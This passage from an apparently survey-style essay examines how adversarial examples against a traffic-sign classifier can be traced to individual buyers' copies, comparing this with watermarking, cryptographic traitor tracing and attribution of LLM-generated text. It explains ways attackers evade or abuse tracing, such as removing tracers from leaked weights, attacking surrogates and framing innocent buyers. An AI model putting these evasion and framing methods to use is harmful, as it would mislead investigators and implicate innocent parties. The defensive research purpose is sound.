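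Without the original image, both methods rely on how the copies respond. A hard-label attacker cannot easily separate the tracer from the classifier, but a mask is vulnerable to the pixel-by-pixel search described above. For attacks sent as digital files, a seller might put both a tracer and a mask in the same copy and treat agreement between them as stronger evidence. This would help most if the two methods tend to make different mistakes, which would need to be tested.

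### Examples made on unmarked models

If a seller has distributed copies without tracers or masks, an investigator can still look for traces that the attack itself left, as *Adversarial Attack Attribution* does. Researchers generate many adversarial examples on known models and label each with the attack used or with properties of the source model, such as the type of network. They then train a classifier to predict these labels for new examples. This works because an attack follows the gradients of its source model, and networks with different architectures have different gradients.

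Such a prediction cannot identify a buyer, because the ten carmakers' copies share one architecture. The second network can predict only architectures in its training data, which may not include the right one. The alteration also depends on the image and the attack, so it is linked less closely to the source model than to a planted mask.

The method could still help an investigator decide whether to accuse anyone, since tracers and masks can only be used to pick out one of the seller's buyers. If the alteration looks typical of a different architecture, the investigator has reason to doubt that the source is one of those buyers. An alteration that looks typical of the seller's own architecture only weakly supports continuing, because a rival may use the same standard network.

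## Whether tracing adversarial examples is a stronger form of watermarking

Tracers and pixel masks work from a single altered image, whereas reading a watermark requires a model. Fang and colleagues write that, "in a certain sense", tracing adversarial examples "can be viewed as a stronger form of watermarking", because watermarking traces a modified copy of a model while their method needs only the adversarial examples made with that copy. They do not define "stronger" or take the argument further.

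### What watermarking usually means

Fang and colleagues describe watermarking schemes as attempts to generate multiple models so that an investigator can trace a modified copy. This describes recipient marks, which are not the main subject of the survey they cite, *A Survey on Model Watermarking Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020). Boenisch writes that in most schemes every copy holds the same watermark.

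Boenisch describes user-specific marks as a major focus of research but lists only two schemes that provide them, DeepMarks and one that trains a serial number into the network. In the second scheme, the owner creates the number with a private signing key, and a certification authority endorses it. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it trigger inputs, extracts the number from its answers and verifies the number with the authority.

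The published version of the survey, *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2021), has the same balance. Of the 18 schemes Boenisch rates, only those two tell copies apart. Seven of the others can carry a string of bits, however, and she notes that an owner could use such a scheme to mark individual copies.

The claim that tracing adversarial examples is a stronger form of watermarking makes sense as a comparison with recipient marks, which also aim to identify one copy. An ownership watermark serves a different purpose because it can show that a suspect model came from the seller, while the published tracing rule assumes that the attacker used one of the seller's copies.

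### Whether one ability implies the other

One precise meaning of "stronger" is that anyone who can trace adversarial examples can also trace copies, but not the reverse.

Suppose the rival's online service secretly forwards every customer's photograph to Buyer 7's sealed copy and returns the answer. The seller suspects that one of the ten copies is behind the service but doesn't know which. It can run HopSkipJump against the service until it has an adversarial example, then apply the tracing rule to that example. Because the copy behind the service answered the attack's queries, tracing the example identifies that copy.

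Unlike an investigator with a road sign, the seller can make as many examples as its queries allow. If the rule were right only 70% of the time, the lowest figure in the five-copy tests, and its errors were independent, a majority of 25 examples would point to the right copy about 98% of the time. The seller can also push each example well past the decision boundary, which suits a rule that picks the copy an image fools most strongly.

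The seller can run a less demanding test without the tracing rule. It makes an adversarial example for each of its ten copies, discarding any that also fool another copy. Suitable examples are easy to find with a strong tracer, since about nine in ten of Fang and colleagues' HopSkipJump examples fooled only their source. The seller then sends the ten images to the service. If the service uses Buyer 7's copy, it should misclassify the seventh image and get the other nine right. This effectively turns the tracer into a recipient mark, with the adversarial examples as triggers.

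A watermark that identifies a leaked copy does not necessarily make adversarial examples traceable. Suppose two copies give different answers to 100 secret noise images and identical answers to everything else. Those 100 images are enough to tell which copy leaked. But an attacker who starts from a photograph of a stop sign has no reason to send any of them, so both copies answer every query identically. If the attacker makes the same random choices, the attack produces the same image on either copy, and no method could determine from that image which copy was used.

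The same is true of a mark in the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged. A seller could put the neurons in a different order for each buyer and recognise a leaked file by that order, but the order does not affect the network's answers. In practice, marked copies usually differ slightly on other inputs too, because training a network to carry a mark changes many weights at once. An adversarial example might therefore carry some accidental evidence of its source, but a recipient mark is not designed to provide it.

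By this test, Fang and colleagues are right, as long as the suspect copy still has its tracer. Their experiments do not show how well tracing works after someone fine-tunes or prunes a copy. The examples used to tell copies apart may also be fragile, because they depend on small differences near the decision boundary.

### An attacker who has the weights

But if a weights file is posted on a forum, anyone who can read it can delete the tracer, as with the attractors, and doing so makes the model slightly more accurate. Without their tracers, all ten copies are the same classifier and cannot be told apart.

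If the thief then makes an adversarial example on the bare classifier, the image has no particular connection to the leaked copy. The rule still selects a buyer, but only by chance. Masks are no safer, because a thief with the weights can read the list of ignored pixel values instead of finding it by experiment.

Fang and colleagues exclude this attacker by assuming that buyers can only query their copies, and Cheng and colleagues' tests also use black-box attacks. The assumption also limits the implication, because while the protection holds, a "leaked copy" can only be one that a buyer resells access to, as in the forwarding service example. Once somebody breaks the protection and posts the weights, the posted copy may no longer contain the tracer.

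Watermarking research does consider attackers who have the model's weights. In Boenisch's threat model, the attacker may know that a watermark exists, hold the model's parameters, know the scheme, have some of the training data or even have part of the watermark. She requires watermarks to resist removal and lists fine-tuning, pruning and distillation among the possible attacks. The removal tests on eleven schemes showed that many marks fail against such attacks, but designers at least regard the failure as a defect.

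She also mentions that some thieves may want a model's parameters because having them makes it easier to craft adversarial examples. Adversarial-example tracing is therefore weakest against a thief who steals a model to attack it.

### How the methods compare

Adversarial-example tracing needs less evidence than watermarking but assumes an attacker with less access:

| | Ownership watermark | Recipient mark | Adversarial-example tracing |
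|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | The suspect model's weights or its answers | The suspect model's weights or its answers | One adversarial example; some mask methods also need the original image |
| Attacker's access | Often the weights | Often the weights | Black-box only |
| Copies tested | Not applicable: one mark for all | 100 in a test on handwritten digits | Five in most tracer tests, ten at most |
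| Control of false accusations | Calculable if the key or labels are random | Tardos codes set a limit under the marking assumption | No proven limit, and no option to accuse nobody |
| Collusion | No effect, since all copies hold the same mark | Codes allow for a chosen number of colluders | Two colluders cut tracer accuracy from 98.0% to 50.0%; separate classifiers restored it to 97.5% |
| What a correct result shows | The model came from the seller | The model came from one buyer's copy | Someone used one buyer's copy to make the input |

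The row on false accusations matters most to an innocent buyer. Boenisch describes two competing requirements. Reliability means detecting stolen models, and integrity means not accusing honest parties. Her extreme example is a test that declares every model stolen, which would never miss a stolen model but would also accuse every honest party. A tracing rule that always selects a buyer has a similar fault.

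To correct this with a minimum score, a seller would have to measure how often signs from outside the list exceed it. No one can calculate that rate from the published tests, because every example in them came from a copy on the list.

### Surrogates and outside models

A buyer who knows about the tracer can avoid attacking their own copy directly. They can collect the copy's answers to many road photographs, train a surrogate model on them, and make the adversarial example on the surrogate with a white-box method such as PGD.

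Whether the example can still be traced to the buyer depends on what the surrogate has learned. Boenisch, following earlier work, distinguishes between stealing a model through queries to get one that does the same task about as well and stealing it to reproduce the original's answers closely, including its mistakes. The first kind of surrogate probably learns little about the tracer, because copies with different tracers agree on most ordinary photographs. A surrogate trained on many queries near the decision boundary, where the tracer does affect the answer, could learn more about it. Fang and colleagues tested only examples made directly on a copy, so their figures don't show how well tracing would work for examples made on a surrogate.

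A tracer equivalent to an entangled watermark would have to influence a copy's ordinary answers enough for a surrogate to inherit it, but this influence would also make the copies less accurate.

An attacker could also use a public traffic-sign model instead of a buyer's copy. The rule would then pick a buyer more or less at random, so the seller would need separate evidence that a buyer was involved, such as a record of thousands of unusual queries.

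### Who used the copy, and who can frame a buyer

Even a correct trace does not establish who made the attack. Fang and colleagues imagine a malicious buyer who uses "its self-driving vehicle" to find an adversarial road sign. If the buyer is a carmaker, all of its customers drive cars with the same copy, and any of them could have made the sign. If a customer did, tracing would lead to the carmaker, which had done nothing wrong.

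The seller could instead put a different copy in every car, so that the result would point to one vehicle, but this would require far more copies. The permutation method's limit of 1,806 copies for traffic signs is lower than the number of cars in a popular model line, and Fang and colleagues tested the scrambling method with only ten copies. The car may also have been stolen, rented or sold since the seller recorded its owner.

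Framing another buyer is easy because tracing identifies the copy used to make an adversarial example, not the person who made it. An employee of Buyer 3 could rent one of Buyer 7's cars, use it to find an adversarial sign and put the sign on a public road. The tracing rule would correctly trace the sign to Buyer 7's copy. The employee wouldn't need to know anything about tracers or break any hardware.

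An attacker can try to frame another buyer by stopping the attack at the decision boundary of their own copy, but this is less certain because they cannot choose which buyer the tracer rule will identify.

Tracing adversarial examples makes it even easier for a dishonest seller to frame a buyer than a recipient mark does. The seller needs only an image rather than a whole leaked model, and it could make one on Buyer 7's copy within minutes and claim to have found it. Evidence of where the sign came from, such as a police photograph, would at least make the fraud harder.

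### A proven version from cryptography

Cryptographers have made a similar comparison between watermarking and tracing, but with formal definitions and proofs. Their work concerns pseudorandom functions. Such a function $F$ has a secret key $k$, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. To encrypt a message $m$, the sender picks a random number $r$ and sends

$$\big(r,\; m\oplus F(k,r)\big),$$

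where $\oplus$ combines two strings of bits so that applying the same string again undoes it. Only somebody who can compute $F(k,r)$ can recover the message.

A company could give each user a slightly different version of the key, marked with the user's name, and later look for the name in a pirated program. Earlier watermarking schemes guaranteed that the name would be found only if the program still gave the original function's exact outputs on a large enough share of inputs. *Beyond Software Watermarking* (Goyal, Kim and colleagues, 2021) showed why this guarantee is too weak. A pirate can write a program that computes only the first quarter of each output's bits. The guarantee doesn't cover this program because its outputs are incomplete, but the program still breaks the encryption. If an encrypted picture uses 8 bits for each pixel's brightness, the pirate gets the top two bits and can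 see the picture in four shades.

Goyal and colleagues therefore define tracing by the harm a program does. Their traceable pseudorandom functions cover any program that can distinguish the function's outputs at random inputs from random strings noticeably better than by guessing. A program that preserves the function can do this, and so can the program that computes a quarter of the bits. The new definition is stronger in the exact sense that it covers every program the old one did and others as well. Fang and colleagues similarly trace a harmful image instead of a model that resembles the original.

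#### How the cryptographic tracing works

Every input to the function has a hidden index, and a user's key works only on inputs whose index is no higher than the user's number. User 7's key, for example, works on inputs with an index up to 7 and fails on higher ones. The tracer can create inputs with any index, but a pirate cannot see an input's index.

The tracer runs the pirated program on inputs with increasing indices and measures how well the program does. The program must work at index 0, because those inputs look like ordinary random ones, and it must fail at the top of the range, where no key works. Its performance therefore drops somewhere in between, and it can drop only just after the number of a user whose key went into the program.

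Suppose Buyers 3 and 7 build a program together. Its advantage over guessing is 0.40 for indices 0 to 3, 0.25 for 4 to 7, and zero from 8 up. The drops after 3 and 7 identify both buyers. The Boneh–Shaw code identifies colluders in a similar way, because a change must occur somewhere between two known ends and only certain buyers could have caused it.

#### The guarantee that neural tracing lacks

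Goyal and colleagues require two conditions to hold against every attacker with realistic computing power:

$$\Pr[\text{an innocent user is named}]\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

$$\Pr[\text{only guilty users are named, and at least one}]\ge \Pr[\text{the program is useful}]-\mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

A larger security parameter $\lambda$ means a stronger scheme, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for any constant $c$. The first condition limits false accusations, and the second ensures that practically every useful program is traced to a culprit.

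The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. One version relies on standard assumptions about lattices and covers an attacker with one user's key. Another covers any number of attackers who combine their keys, but it needs indistinguishability obfuscation, a method of scrambling programs that relies on stronger assumptions.

Neither tracers nor masks have a guarantee of this kind. The tracer rule is certain to work only on examples that fool only their source copy. In other cases, success rates have been measured against particular attacks, and these are little help in predicting performance against a new attack.

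The guarantee would also not carry over easily, because the cryptographic tracer can query a pirated program thousands of times with inputs of its own choosing, whereas an adversarial example is a single fixed image. Goyal and colleagues discuss a close equivalent, a program that stores one input of the function with its output and recognises only that pair. Such a program can pass a test in which it chooses the input, but it cannot be traced, because users' keys agree on almost every input and the pair could have come from any user's key. Goyal and colleagues exclude it by requiring a program to work on random inputs, and point out that a single pair is useless to a pirate anyway.

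A single adversarial sign can be useful to an attacker, but it may also be traceable, because the seller has made the copies differ near the decision boundary and the attacker found the sign by searching one copy's boundary. If the attacker uses only weaknesses that all the copies share, however, the sign, like the stored pair, contains no evidence of its source.

Outsiders also make tracing harder. Without a key, nobody can break a secure pseudorandom function, so a useful program must come from someone who had a key. But anybody can train a sign classifier, and some attacks on it will transfer to the buyers' copies. A malicious buyer could do the same without using their own copy. If ten buyers did this, their signs would all be of the same kind, and no rule could identify the right buyer more than one time in ten. The second condition therefore cannot be met for all harmful signs unless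 the copies resist every attack that an outsider could make.

Goyal and colleagues' definition also lets the attacker obtain the function's values under an innocent user's key, at inputs of the attacker's choice, and requires that the attacker still be unable to incriminate that user. This is feasible because values at some inputs reveal nothing useful about the rest. With a classifier, however, an attacker would query the innocent buyer's copy to make an adversarial example that traces to it.

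A seller might still be able to offer a weaker guarantee, that it would name an innocent buyer in at most one investigation in 1,000, including investigations where no buyer was involved. It would have to accept that some guilty buyers would escape. It would also need a rule that allows it to accuse no one, and a way to bound the scores of innocent buyers' copies for any image the attacker submits.

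### Attributing generated text

Investigators face a related problem when a language model has written disinformation or helped with a cyberattack. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) examines whether they can identify the model from its text alone. "Adversarial" here refers to hostile use of a model, not to altered inputs that fool one.

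They use a framework that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. An investigator sees an endless stream of texts from one model, in which every text the model can produce appears at least once. After each text she names a model, and she succeeds if she eventually settles on the right one. Cebrian and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Candidate models | Only which texts a model can produce matters | Models also differ in how likely each text is |
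|---|---|---|
| Infinitely many | Identification can fail | Identification can fail |
| A finite list | Identification always succeeds eventually | Identification can fail, even with two models |

The two results for infinite lists follow from Gold's work. The investigator can never be sure which model she is seeing if one model can produce infinitely many texts and, for every finite set of those texts, another candidate can produce that set but not all the rest. If the list is finite and each model can produce a different set of texts, she can wait for texts that rule out the narrower candidates.

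The result for two models is original to Cebrian and colleagues. Their example uses two models that output only strings of the letter x. Both can output strings of every length, but Model 1 outputs a single x 37.5% of the time and Model 2 62.5% of the time. The models differ only in how often they output each string, and Gold's framework does not require the stream to reflect those frequencies. An adversary can therefore present the strings in order of length, which gives the same stream for both models.

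Cebrian and colleagues' claim that unlimited data cannot help applies only to texts that somebody has selected to hide the difference between the models. They acknowledge that random samples would reveal it. If the investigator saw 100 texts drawn at random from one of the models, she could count the single x's and guess Model 1 if there were fewer than 50. She would be wrong less than 1% of the time. An attacker who chooses which texts to publish has some control over what the investigator sees, but perhaps not the complete control that the proof allows.

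Their second argument concerns the number of suspects. They counted 359 language models and 112 data sets in a public catalogue as of January 2025. Fine-tuning each open model on any one of those data sets would give more than 30,000 possible variants, a number that had been doubling about every six months. Allowing up to three data sets per model raises the total to nearly ten million. Most of these variants may never have existed, but an investigator cannot rule out a private one she has never seen.

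Computing power is less of an obstacle for a single investigation. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 1.3 seconds to check a text of 100,000 tokens against every catalogued model, under optimistic assumptions and with all the weights available. They estimate that checking everything people in the United States generate in a year would take 200 years.

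The seller of the sign classifier has a much easier problem in some respects, because it has a short list of copies, holds the weights of each and has deliberately made them different. Many models could have produced the same text, whereas an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has adjusted, often over thousands of queries, until one particular copy failed. A single image can therefore sometimes be enough to identify the copy, while Cebrian and colleagues regard a single text as far too little. If the attacker might have used a model outside the list, however, the seller also faces an open-ended set of candidate models.

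Attribution in practice does not always require identifying the exact model. In January 2024, a robocall with a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged voters in New Hampshire to skip the primary. Cebrian and colleagues recount that independent analysts traced features of the sound to the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, which said it could not comment on specific incidents. The analysis did not show who had used the company's technology. Cebrian and colleagues say that responsibility ultimately lies with people and that finding the model is a step towards finding them. They recommend building traceability into models beforehand, as tracers and masks also do.

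### Whether tracing deters attackers

Fang and colleagues say that tracing could deter attacks as well as help to investigate them. Boenisch similarly suggests that watermarks might discourage theft, though she later calls watermarking a passive defence because it detects theft without preventing it. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution* describes a similar approach in encrypted broadcasting, where a provider tries to discourage piracy by examining a pirate decoder and identifying at least one customer who helped to build it. None of these works measures whether potential attackers change their behaviour.

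An attacker's risk depends only partly on the accuracy of the tracing rule. Suppose investigators recover one doctored sign in five, the rule identifies the right copy for 90% of those, and half of the correct results lead to a penalty. The attacker can then expect a penalty for 9% of signs. A perfect rule would raise this only to 10%, whereas recovering twice as many signs would raise it to 18%.

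False accusations harm innocent buyers and also weaken deterrence. A buyer has a reason to behave only if misconduct makes punishment more likely. If the seller accused one of ten buyers at random after every incident, an honest buyer would run the same risk as a dishonest one. A rule that is right 75% of the time, the tracer's lowest rate on transferable HopSkipJump examples, would deter better. The dishonest buyer would face a 75% risk of accusation, and each of the other nine would face about 3% if the errors fell evenly on them.

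Deterrence also requires attackers to know that tracing exists. The seller can announce that every copy is traceable but keep the permutations or masks secret, so the announcement need not conflict with Boenisch's requirement that a watermark be undetectable. But a determined attacker who learns of the tracing can use a surrogate, stop at the decision boundary or rent somebody else's car. The announcement is more likely to deter a buyer who has only their own copy and does not know these methods.
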